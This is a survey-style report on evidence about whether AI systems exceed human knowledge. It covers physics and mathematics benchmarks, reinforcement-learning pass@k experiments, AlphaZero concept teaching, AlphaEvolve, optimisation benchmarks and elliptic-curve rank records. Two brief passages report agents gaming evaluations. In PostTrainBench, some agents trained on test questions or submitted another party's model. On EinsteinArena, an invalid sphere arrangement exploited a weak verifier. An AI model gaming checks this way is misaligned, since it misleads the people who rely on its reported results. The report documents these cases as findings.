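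Astra failed only one problem, which the writer had constructed backwards by starting with an equation and asking solvers to recover it from its curve. This resembles the planted questions discussed earlier. No model solved the problem, although its wording was also imprecise and the intended solution did not strictly follow the rules.

At first, Astra seemed to have failed several other problems. When the team consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

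These cases contradict the simple form of the argument about answer keys. The model correctly answered problems that the specialists had gotten wrong, so it could not have been copying the key or repeating what the specialists believed.

The cases are nevertheless a modest exception. They fit the first sense of "beyond" because no one had recorded the correct answer, but no one had seriously tried and failed to find it. The specialists made a mistake in a calculation they knew how to do, and could confirm the right answer once they looked for the error. Chandra and colleagues call such problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. They had asked contributors to publish important open results instead of submitting them.

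Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the team cannot rule out that answers leaked to the companies that make the models. AI also helped produce the answer key for those problems, so the test partly compared one AI's calculation with another's.

Even where the specialists' answers were right from the start, the results weaken the common argument that high scores come from retrieving answers. In most cases, only one specialist or a small group had the answer, and Astra reached it independently. A physicist elsewhere who needed the same calculation could not have found it anywhere, but Astra could have produced it. This is good evidence that Astra could do similar calculations that nobody had done yet.

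### Easy questions that models still miss

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that need no special knowledge, so it can help check whether a system that can do an expert's calculations also handles simple tasks reliably. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team wrote new questions and released only about a fifth of them, which limits contamination.

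The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average score fell to about 86%. Some fall is inevitable, since a system with a 97% chance of getting each question right, and independent errors, would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

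These figures do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing, and the reviewers also wanted failures that would look absurd. Humanity's Last Exam has the same bias, but among hard questions. The results also cast little doubt on the physics scores, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and the physics problems were in text.

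These results support Mitchell's warning that a model's test score may not predict its performance outside the test the way a person's score does. A person who can adapt a calculation in quantum gravity can almost certainly count mugs, but we can't safely assume the same of an AI model.

Inconsistency matters less when someone can check the answers. A model that finds a correct factorisation once in 20 tries is useful if a program can recognise it and discard the other 19 answers. The model's single-try reliability matters much more when nobody can tell which of the 20 answers is correct.

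### Speed, cost and breadth

The evidence that AI is cheaper than experts is strong. Astra's average cost is $2.33 for a calculation that would take an expert about a day. If that day costs $400, Astra is roughly 170 times cheaper. This leaves out the work of finding a worthwhile problem, stating it precisely and checking the result. Costs have also been falling. OpenAI's entry in First Proof cost $117 for ten problems in June and $36 in October, when it solved two more. But solving the last few problems is expensive. ProofCouncil spent $1,888 in October to solve two more than Astra did alone.

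Speed is harder to measure because these exams have better records of time limits than of working time. In the June round of First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent a total of 5.8 hours on the nine problems with recorded times. The contributors had needed between a few hours and several months per problem. But the model solved only about half of the ten problems, so the comparison is partly between the contributors' finished proofs and the model's failed attempts.

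The physics results are better evidence of breadth than a large quiz. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and each problem required a whole calculation instead of one recalled fact. Astra could therefore do specialist work in nearly all the areas tested.

None of these exams measures how often a system succeeds when nobody knows whether a solution is within reach. Every First Proof problem had a proof of at most 12 pages, and a specialist had calculated the answer to every physics problem. Researchers also have to decide which problem to work on, and when to replace one that is too hard with a simpler one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current agents are poor at both, but they had not measured this.

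A high score on solved problems does not guarantee a high score on unsolved ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. The model scored 3%, compared with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

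## Experiments on whether training adds reasoning or only speeds it up

Developers usually train a reasoning model in two main stages. The first produces a base model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems that a program can mark, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

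Critics question whether a model trained to imitate people can ever do better than they do, and whether reinforcement learning does more than help the model find sooner what the base model could already have produced. The second doubt resembles the objection that machines merely give known answers faster, but it compares a model with an earlier version of itself instead of with people.

### Outplaying the players it imitates

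*Transcendence* (2024) showed that chess models trained on records of people's games can outplay those people. The models did this at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time.

Suppose that in every position seven out of ten players find the good move, and the other three each make a different mistake. A model that plays each move as often as the players do will make a mistake 30% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move will never make one. If the players share a weakness, however, and six out of ten make the same mistake in a position, the second model will make that mistake every time.

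*Transcendence* attributes the improvement to removing errors and offers no evidence of novel abstract reasoning. In the example above, each good move had been found by at least one player. The model beats each individual player by pooling what the players know, much as a system can on a broad exam.

### Counting successes over many tries

To find out what reinforcement learning adds, researchers often compare models' pass@k scores at different values of *k*, the number of tries. For each problem they draw *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number of correct ones, *c*. The estimate is

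pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain no correct answer. If two of ten samples are correct, there are 120 possible groups of three, of which 56 contain only wrong answers. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its problems.

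A model can do better than another at one value of *k* and worse at a higher one. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving any problem on each try. After training, it might have a 90% chance per try on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 60.0% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
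| 100 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

Training seems to have made the model more than ten times better when it gets one try but to have removed its ability to solve two-fifths of the problems when it gets 100, and both descriptions are accurate.

### Evidence that base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion. Each model typically got 128, 256 or 1,024 tries per problem, depending on the benchmark.

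The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of tries grew. In one run, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on the same problems during training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
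| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

After training, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9% on 821 problems it had not practised. Any new problem-solving ability would have been most likely to show on the problems it had practised. In another comparison, on 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

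Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made the models find solutions more efficiently without teaching them new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised scores no matter how many tries the models were given. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their result.

### Why a problem that always fails teaches nothing

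The usual training method, GRPO, may explain this. The model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

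If all eight attempts fail, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt fails all eight about 99% of the time. The hardest problems, where a new method would be most useful, therefore contribute least to training.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to expand the range of problems a model can solve. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 tries at each problem to find the limit of its ability. They then trained it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit and resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models. With reinforcement learning alone, it fell by 0.5 points. But the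 models learned the missing methods from the teacher rather than discovering them.

### Lucky guesses

With enough tries, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure than ordinary pass@k in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counting a try only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained version stayed clearly ahead under the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 tries. The difference was less clear on two other benchmarks, and there was no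 improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

Another language model judged the reasoning because there was too much for people to read. That model sometimes gave different verdicts on the same solution, although the team checked some of its hardest decisions by hand.

Guessing cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. The base models also overtook the trained ones at programming, where a guessed program would almost never pass every test. They also read the base model's correct answers to problems that it rarely solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound solution for five of six such problems on AIME 2024, and for 24 of 25 in a set of school-level questions. These samples are small, but they show that the base model was often doing more than guessing.

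### Longer training

Another reply is that most experiments stopped too early. ProRL, a project involving researchers at the chip company Nvidia, continued reinforcement learning for much longer. Its developers reported in 2025 that the model could then solve puzzles that the base model could not. Long runs are hard to keep stable, though. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one in which programming scores suddenly dropped and researchers had to reset part of the training process before continuing.

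Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash?* with at least 1,024 tries per question. Out of about 3,400 questions, ProRL's second version solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Most of the gains were outside mathematics.

The results varied widely between puzzles. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, the trained model solved 96% on the first try and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% on the first try and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 tries the base model solved 40% and the trained model 30%. On three other puzzles, the trained model still solved more than the base model at the largest number of tries.

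These comparisons depend on what it means for a base model to be one that "could already" solve a problem. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. With unlimited tries, a base model could therefore produce any answer, including a proof that nobody has found. The claim that training adds nothing new is informative only if it specifies a number of tries. If nobody would pay for 2,048 tries, a solution that needs that many is out of practical reach until training makes it likely on the first try.

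### Problems that base models never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a clearer case in *RL Grokking Recipe* by adapting Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen before, and wrote new puzzles. In one group of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a particular sequence of colours.

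A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of these puzzles in 128 tries each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, because every attempt failed. The researchers therefore first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, and later only for complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles. It then improved abruptly and eventually solved all of them. On a harder group of puzzles, partial rewards produced no complete solutions.

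It is hard to rule out that a base model's training text contained the necessary method. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch on an invented puzzle. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying rules such as "replace *ae* with *c*". On the harder puzzles, it did not have enough space to write out every step.

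The base model solved none of the 32 puzzles at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded only properly formatted solutions that ended in the correct letter, the model could solve such puzzles reliably within 16 tries. The team knew all the rules, so they could check how it did this, and they found that it had learned to merge steps. For example, if the rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*, it would turn *bae* directly into *a*. The base model's training data contained no merged steps. The team found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

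This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create a procedure not in the training data. But the new procedures compress sequences of steps the model could already perform, and they were necessary only because the full solution was too long. The model became faster, which let it solve problems it could not otherwise have finished.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that the results of reinforcement learning depend on what the model can already do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning can fail to teach even very simple combinations of skills if the base model is poor, because correct steps then lead to correct answers too rarely. In *Select and Improve* (2026), before reinforcement learning began, researchers taught some models to reason forwards from what a problem gives, some to reason backwards, and some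 to do both. The models that had learned both benefited because they had more strategies to choose from. Similarly, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, in models that search for documents, training favoured the search strategies that led to correct answers but added few new ones.

### Extending, combining and replacing methods

A model that learns a method may still be unable to use it on a different kind of problem. *OMEGA*, a mathematics benchmark based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity, separates three ways a new problem can differ from the practice problems (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

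- *Exploratory* problems need the same method on a harder case. The model practises counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then has to do the same for a 12-sided figure.
- *Compositional* problems need a combination of methods. The model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, factorising polynomials. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
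- *Transformative* problems need a different method. The model practises counting the five-letter words it can make from a few letters by listing cases. It then has to count the words of length *n* made from three letters, each available *n* − 1 times. There are 3ⁿ words without that restriction, and it excludes only the three that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems for each experiment. It improved most on exploratory problems, though unevenly. On logic puzzles, its score rose by 61 percentage points on problems as hard as those it had practised and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The model usually learned both of the skills needed for a compositional problem but failed to combine them. Its scores on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero, and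 training lowered its score on one type where the base model had done unusually well.

In programming, training did help a model combine skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving box. It could then handle some pairs of complications 60–70% of the time, up from almost never before training. Combining two simulations may be easier than combining two mathematical ideas, because a programmer can often join separate pieces of code. The model still failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

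The failure of small models in 2025 is weak evidence about the much larger models of late 2026. In August 2026, Epoch AI said it was still unclear how well reinforcement learning generalises to unfamiliar tasks. It noted that newer systems had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, although their developers had probably not trained them on it.

### Where the dispute stands

Two papers from October 2026 examine the improvement more closely. Yang (2026), an independent researcher, compared 20 publicly released models with the versions they had started from in *What Outcome RL Buys*. Yang divided each change in the single-try score into three parts:

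- finishing, which means answering before reaching a length limit;
- reliability, which means being right more often when the model does finish;
- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the reverse.

When the length limit was tight, 82% of the improvement from training came from finishing answers within the limit. On one selection of problems, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. When the starting models already had enough space, most of the improvement from training came from reliability.

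Solving problems beyond the starting model's reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five. In one group of 121 cases, the starting models solved 87 when given 56 more tries. However, all 20 starting models could already reason at length, so the study shows little about what reinforcement learning adds to a model that cannot.

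In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model and its trained version write solutions together. The team used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at only about 4% of positions, and the base model wrote the rest. On 120 AIME problems, with one try at each, the base model scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%.

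The team also tried making the base model favour the answers to which it already gave the highest probability, but this brought no consistent gain on AIME. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed which option the model ranked first at a few important points, rather than only strengthening its existing rankings. This is compatible with Yang's results, because the base model will still produce its second-ranked token in some of its tries.

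The evidence up to December 2026 therefore favours Yue and colleagues' view that the main effect of reinforcement learning on small, publicly available models is usually to make them more reliable and quicker to finish. The experiments with Manufactoria and the letter puzzle are counterexamples to the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can never add a new procedure. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial system.

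Even if the stronger claim were true, it would not limit models to what people know, because it compares trained models with their base models, not with people. Suppose a base model has a one-in-10,000 chance per try of writing a correct proof that no mathematician has found. Training that raises the chance to one in ten adds no new ability by Yue and colleagues' standard if both models get enough tries, but it makes the proof much easier to obtain.

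## Games and optimisation tasks scored without an answer key

People can tell who won a chess game without knowing the best moves, time two programs to see which is faster, or count the spheres in an arrangement. These scores don't require an answer key, so a system can keep improving after it has passed the best people. But it may have passed them by applying a known method faster or for longer, so a superhuman score alone doesn't show that the system has learned anything people didn't know.

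### From imitation to self-play

To build its Go program, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against versions of itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to many commentators. The network that imitated people gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000, but AlphaGo chose it because its search and its estimates of who was winning favoured it.

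AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, started with only the rules. For any position, its network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these to look ahead along promising lines, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays games against itself, and training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search better. Within hours, AlphaZero had played tens of millions of chess games and could beat the strongest conventional program of the time.

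Human players already knew much of what AlphaZero learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, although it was not trained on human games.

People also learned from these programs. Minkyu Shin and three colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to judge the quality of each move. The players' moves improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. They also made previously unseen moves more often, and these were better than earlier novelties. Some players may have copied moves from the programs, but those were still moves that earlier professionals had not found.

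### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A chess program can earn a superhuman rating through calculation alone. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by largely human-written rules. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They looked for the last two in AlphaZero by trying to extract ideas that people could learn.

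They began with pairs of continuations from the same position, one that AlphaZero's search had preferred and one that it had rejected. After each move they recorded the activity in a layer of the network as a list of numbers, *z*. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step. In other words, the weighted sum had to be at least as high throughout the preferred line. They reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Each list of weights was a candidate concept.

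To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used only positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. This student trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. Students improved more on a concept when they trained on its own examples than when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

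The team then tested the concepts for novelty. They passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. In the layer they went on to use, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones. The difference did not come from the boards themselves, since AlphaZero's varied in slightly fewer directions (728 against 730). For each concept, the team tried to reconstruct its weights from the main directions in each set of games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match no matter how many directions the team used, which removed another 27.1%.

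This test shows that AlphaZero's games expressed the concepts better than a sample of human games did, as measured by AlphaZero's own network. It doesn't prove that the concepts were absent from human chess.

Four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues reported the scores as percentages, which imply the following counts.

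| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black can chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster put it in a single move. The detour weakens the cover around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, although it seems to waste time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved.

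Players have long used bishops to provoke pawns in this way, and the team thought the new element might be the planned queen sacrifice. The grandmaster studying this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved valuing space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before that lesson but missed it in one afterwards, and the team concluded that the lesson had probably failed.

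If the lessons worked, they are better evidence of new knowledge than any rating. Studying a dozen or so solutions could not have made the grandmasters calculate faster, so any improvement must have come from ideas compact enough for a person to pick up from examples. Computing power therefore cannot explain all of AlphaZero's advantage. Humans could also check these ideas, since the players could follow and discuss them once they had seen them.

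The experiment is too small to settle the matter, however. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned what sort of move AlphaZero generally plays, rather than the particular concepts. The team ruled this out for the AI students by training some of them on random positions, but had no such comparison group for the grandmasters. The team also didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is more cautious than the first version and says only that the results "suggest an improvement".

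### Why success in games may not carry over

Chess is unusually well suited to machine learning because its rules are complete, a computer can simulate them perfectly, and every game ends in an undisputed result. AlphaZero could therefore make millions of mistakes with almost no consequences. A drug trial, by contrast, may take years to produce one result, which may still be ambiguous, and no simulator can replace the patients.

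Wolf's objection that someone else had already posed the question also applies here. Mathematics and programming are more like games than medicine is, because a computer can often score an attempt within seconds. Researchers have therefore had the most success in these fields with the same approach outside games.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves computer programs by trial and selection, a process that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection.

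1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program, along with an evaluator that scores candidates.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best ones join the collection, and the cycle repeats.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve can maintain several separate populations of programs, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. If it kept only the best program overall, the search could get stuck on a design that no small change improves.

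The user can set a task without knowing the answer but must know how to recognise a better one, which can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. A successful run therefore reflects the experts' understanding of the problem as well as the system's.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The matches are weak evidence of discovery because the language model may have read about the known solutions, but it could not have read about the improved ones. Other teams have since obtained similar results without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system built on the same principle, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results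 on five of nine benchmarks.

One of AlphaEvolve's improvements concerned the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The answer is six in two dimensions but unknown in 11, where AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593. A later attempt at the problem shows how a search can exploit a weak evaluator. Together AI, which runs EinsteinArena, where AI agents compete on such problems, reports that in April 2026 one agent's submission beat all the others although it was invalid, because its spheres overlapped slightly. Other agents spent hours refining it, and the organisers had to improve their verifier overnight because ordinary computer arithmetic was too imprecise to judge the results.

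### A disputed record in matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method to multiply the blocks, and again for each multiplication within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

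The saving of one multiplication compounds on larger matrices. A 1,024×1,024 matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block split again, for five rounds in total. Since (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Mathematicians already had methods that save far more on enormous matrices, though these are impractical at ordinary sizes.

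Google DeepMind presented the result as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. Critics soon pointed out that Shmuel Winograd's method from the 1960s also needs 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, and that Abraham Waksman had reduced the number to 46 in 1970. But both methods assume that *a* × *b* equals *b* × *a*, which holds for numbers but not for matrices. Neither method therefore works when the entries are themselves matrices, so the saving cannot compound on larger matrices. Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had reached 47 in 2022 with a method that does compound, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

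The claim therefore holds if it is narrowed to say that AlphaEvolve found the first method with 48 multiplications that works on both blocks and ordinary numbers. The method used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version without them. A verifier can confirm that a method works and count its multiplications, but it cannot establish who was first. That requires knowledge of the literature, and the answer depends on exactly how the claim is worded.

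### Benchmarks with no top mark

Benchmark makers can build a standard test from many optimisation tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends this approach because scores on such a test can keep rising after systems reach the human baseline.

ALE-Bench uses problems from contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. A typical problem asks for a delivery plan or factory schedule. Finding the perfect one is infeasible, and better plans get higher scores. In July 2025, a human programmer narrowly beat OpenAI's entry in the site's world finals. That December, an agent from Sakana AI, the company that developed ALE-Bench with AtCoder, won a regular contest with more than 800 entrants.

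AlgoTune measures how much a system can speed up programs for more than 150 tasks in mathematics, science and computing while still producing correct output. The 2025 AlgoTune paper reports that its agent made the programs about 1.7 times as fast on average. The paper found no new algorithms in the winning code, and most of the gains came from superficial changes, such as calling a faster library.

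In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small base model and ten hours on one processor to train it into a useful assistant. The base models' makers have released their own trained versions, which average 51.1%. In results published in March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, although agents had beaten the companies' versions on individual skills. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model someone else had trained. Epoch AI observes that 51.1% is not an upper limit on agents' scores. But the companies' versions were general-purpose products, so an agent that outscores them on a few chosen tests has not necessarily become better at training models.

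AlgoTune's finding is the most relevant to whether AI produces new ideas. Its scores are not capped at human performance, but its developers had to read the programs to learn that the improvements came from familiar techniques.

### The elliptic-curve record

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Number theorists study its rational points, where both *x* and *y* are whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets it again at another rational point, (129/100, 383/1000). By drawing more lines and reflecting points across the horizontal axis, you can reach every rational point on this curve from (3, 5), so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

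Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high, and curves of high rank are extremely hard to find. In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, when the previous record was 24, by slicing a K3 surface in the right way so that the slices were elliptic curves (Quanta Magazine, 2024). The method works because all the slices of a well-chosen surface share many independent points, and a few slices happen to have more. A computer can quickly discard most of the others by counting their solutions in simpler arithmetic, where curves of high rank tend to have unusually many. The next record took 18 years, although specialists had expected many to follow quickly.

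| Date | Rank at least | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Elkies |
| August 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 20 August 2026 | 30 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| 23 August 2026 | 31 | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell |
| October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Each record is easy to check. Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* lists 31 points for the rank-31 curve, and a computer can confirm that they lie on the curve and that none of them can be built from the others. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) does the same for the current record, whose equation includes a number with 106 digits. The points prove only a minimum rank, but theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, notes that the record curve's rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold.

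Finding an elliptic curve of rank 30 was one of Epoch AI's open problems for testing AI. *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* explains the hope that an AI would need "a useful new idea" to find one, because such curves are so hard to construct. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), AI-assisted searches raised the record from 29 to 32 with the technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, so it seems that no new idea was needed.

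People also guided the searches. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Alpöge and Howell used a relatively simple prompt, but both know the field well. The model was an internal version of Claude that the public cannot use. Epoch AI now labels the problem "human + AI", meaning it considers AI instrumental in the solution but not autonomous.

Specialists had tried and failed to find a rank-30 curve, so it was beyond what people could answer in the second sense. Finding it is poor evidence of a new way of reasoning, because a person had supplied the method 20 years earlier. A single step had previously taken 18 years, but further progress then took days, which suggests that the obstacle had been the work of searching well rather than a missing idea.

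No such record can show whether ranks have a limit. The American Institute of Mathematics lists that question as an open problem and notes that if there is no limit, AI might discover a construction that proves it. The construction would have to produce curves of ever higher rank, which no one has managed with Elkies's method.

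## Forecasts, predicted experiments and models trained on old text

A test can also use questions whose answers are newer than the model's training text. Some are forecasts, such as next month's inflation, which nobody knows yet. Others test rediscovery, where the answer is well known but missing from the training text, as when a model trained on nothing written after 1911 is asked about a discovery made in 1915.

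### The Brier score

Forecasters normally answer with a probability, and researchers usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines the score for one question as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The overall score is the average across questions, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an election victory that happens and a 30% chance to an interest-rate cut that doesn't. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the average is 0.065. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

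Even an ideal forecaster rarely scores close to zero, because many events are inherently uncertain. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, which has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, but it scores better than the 70% forecast whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. It would take more than 300 independent questions like this to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence.

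### Models against superforecasters

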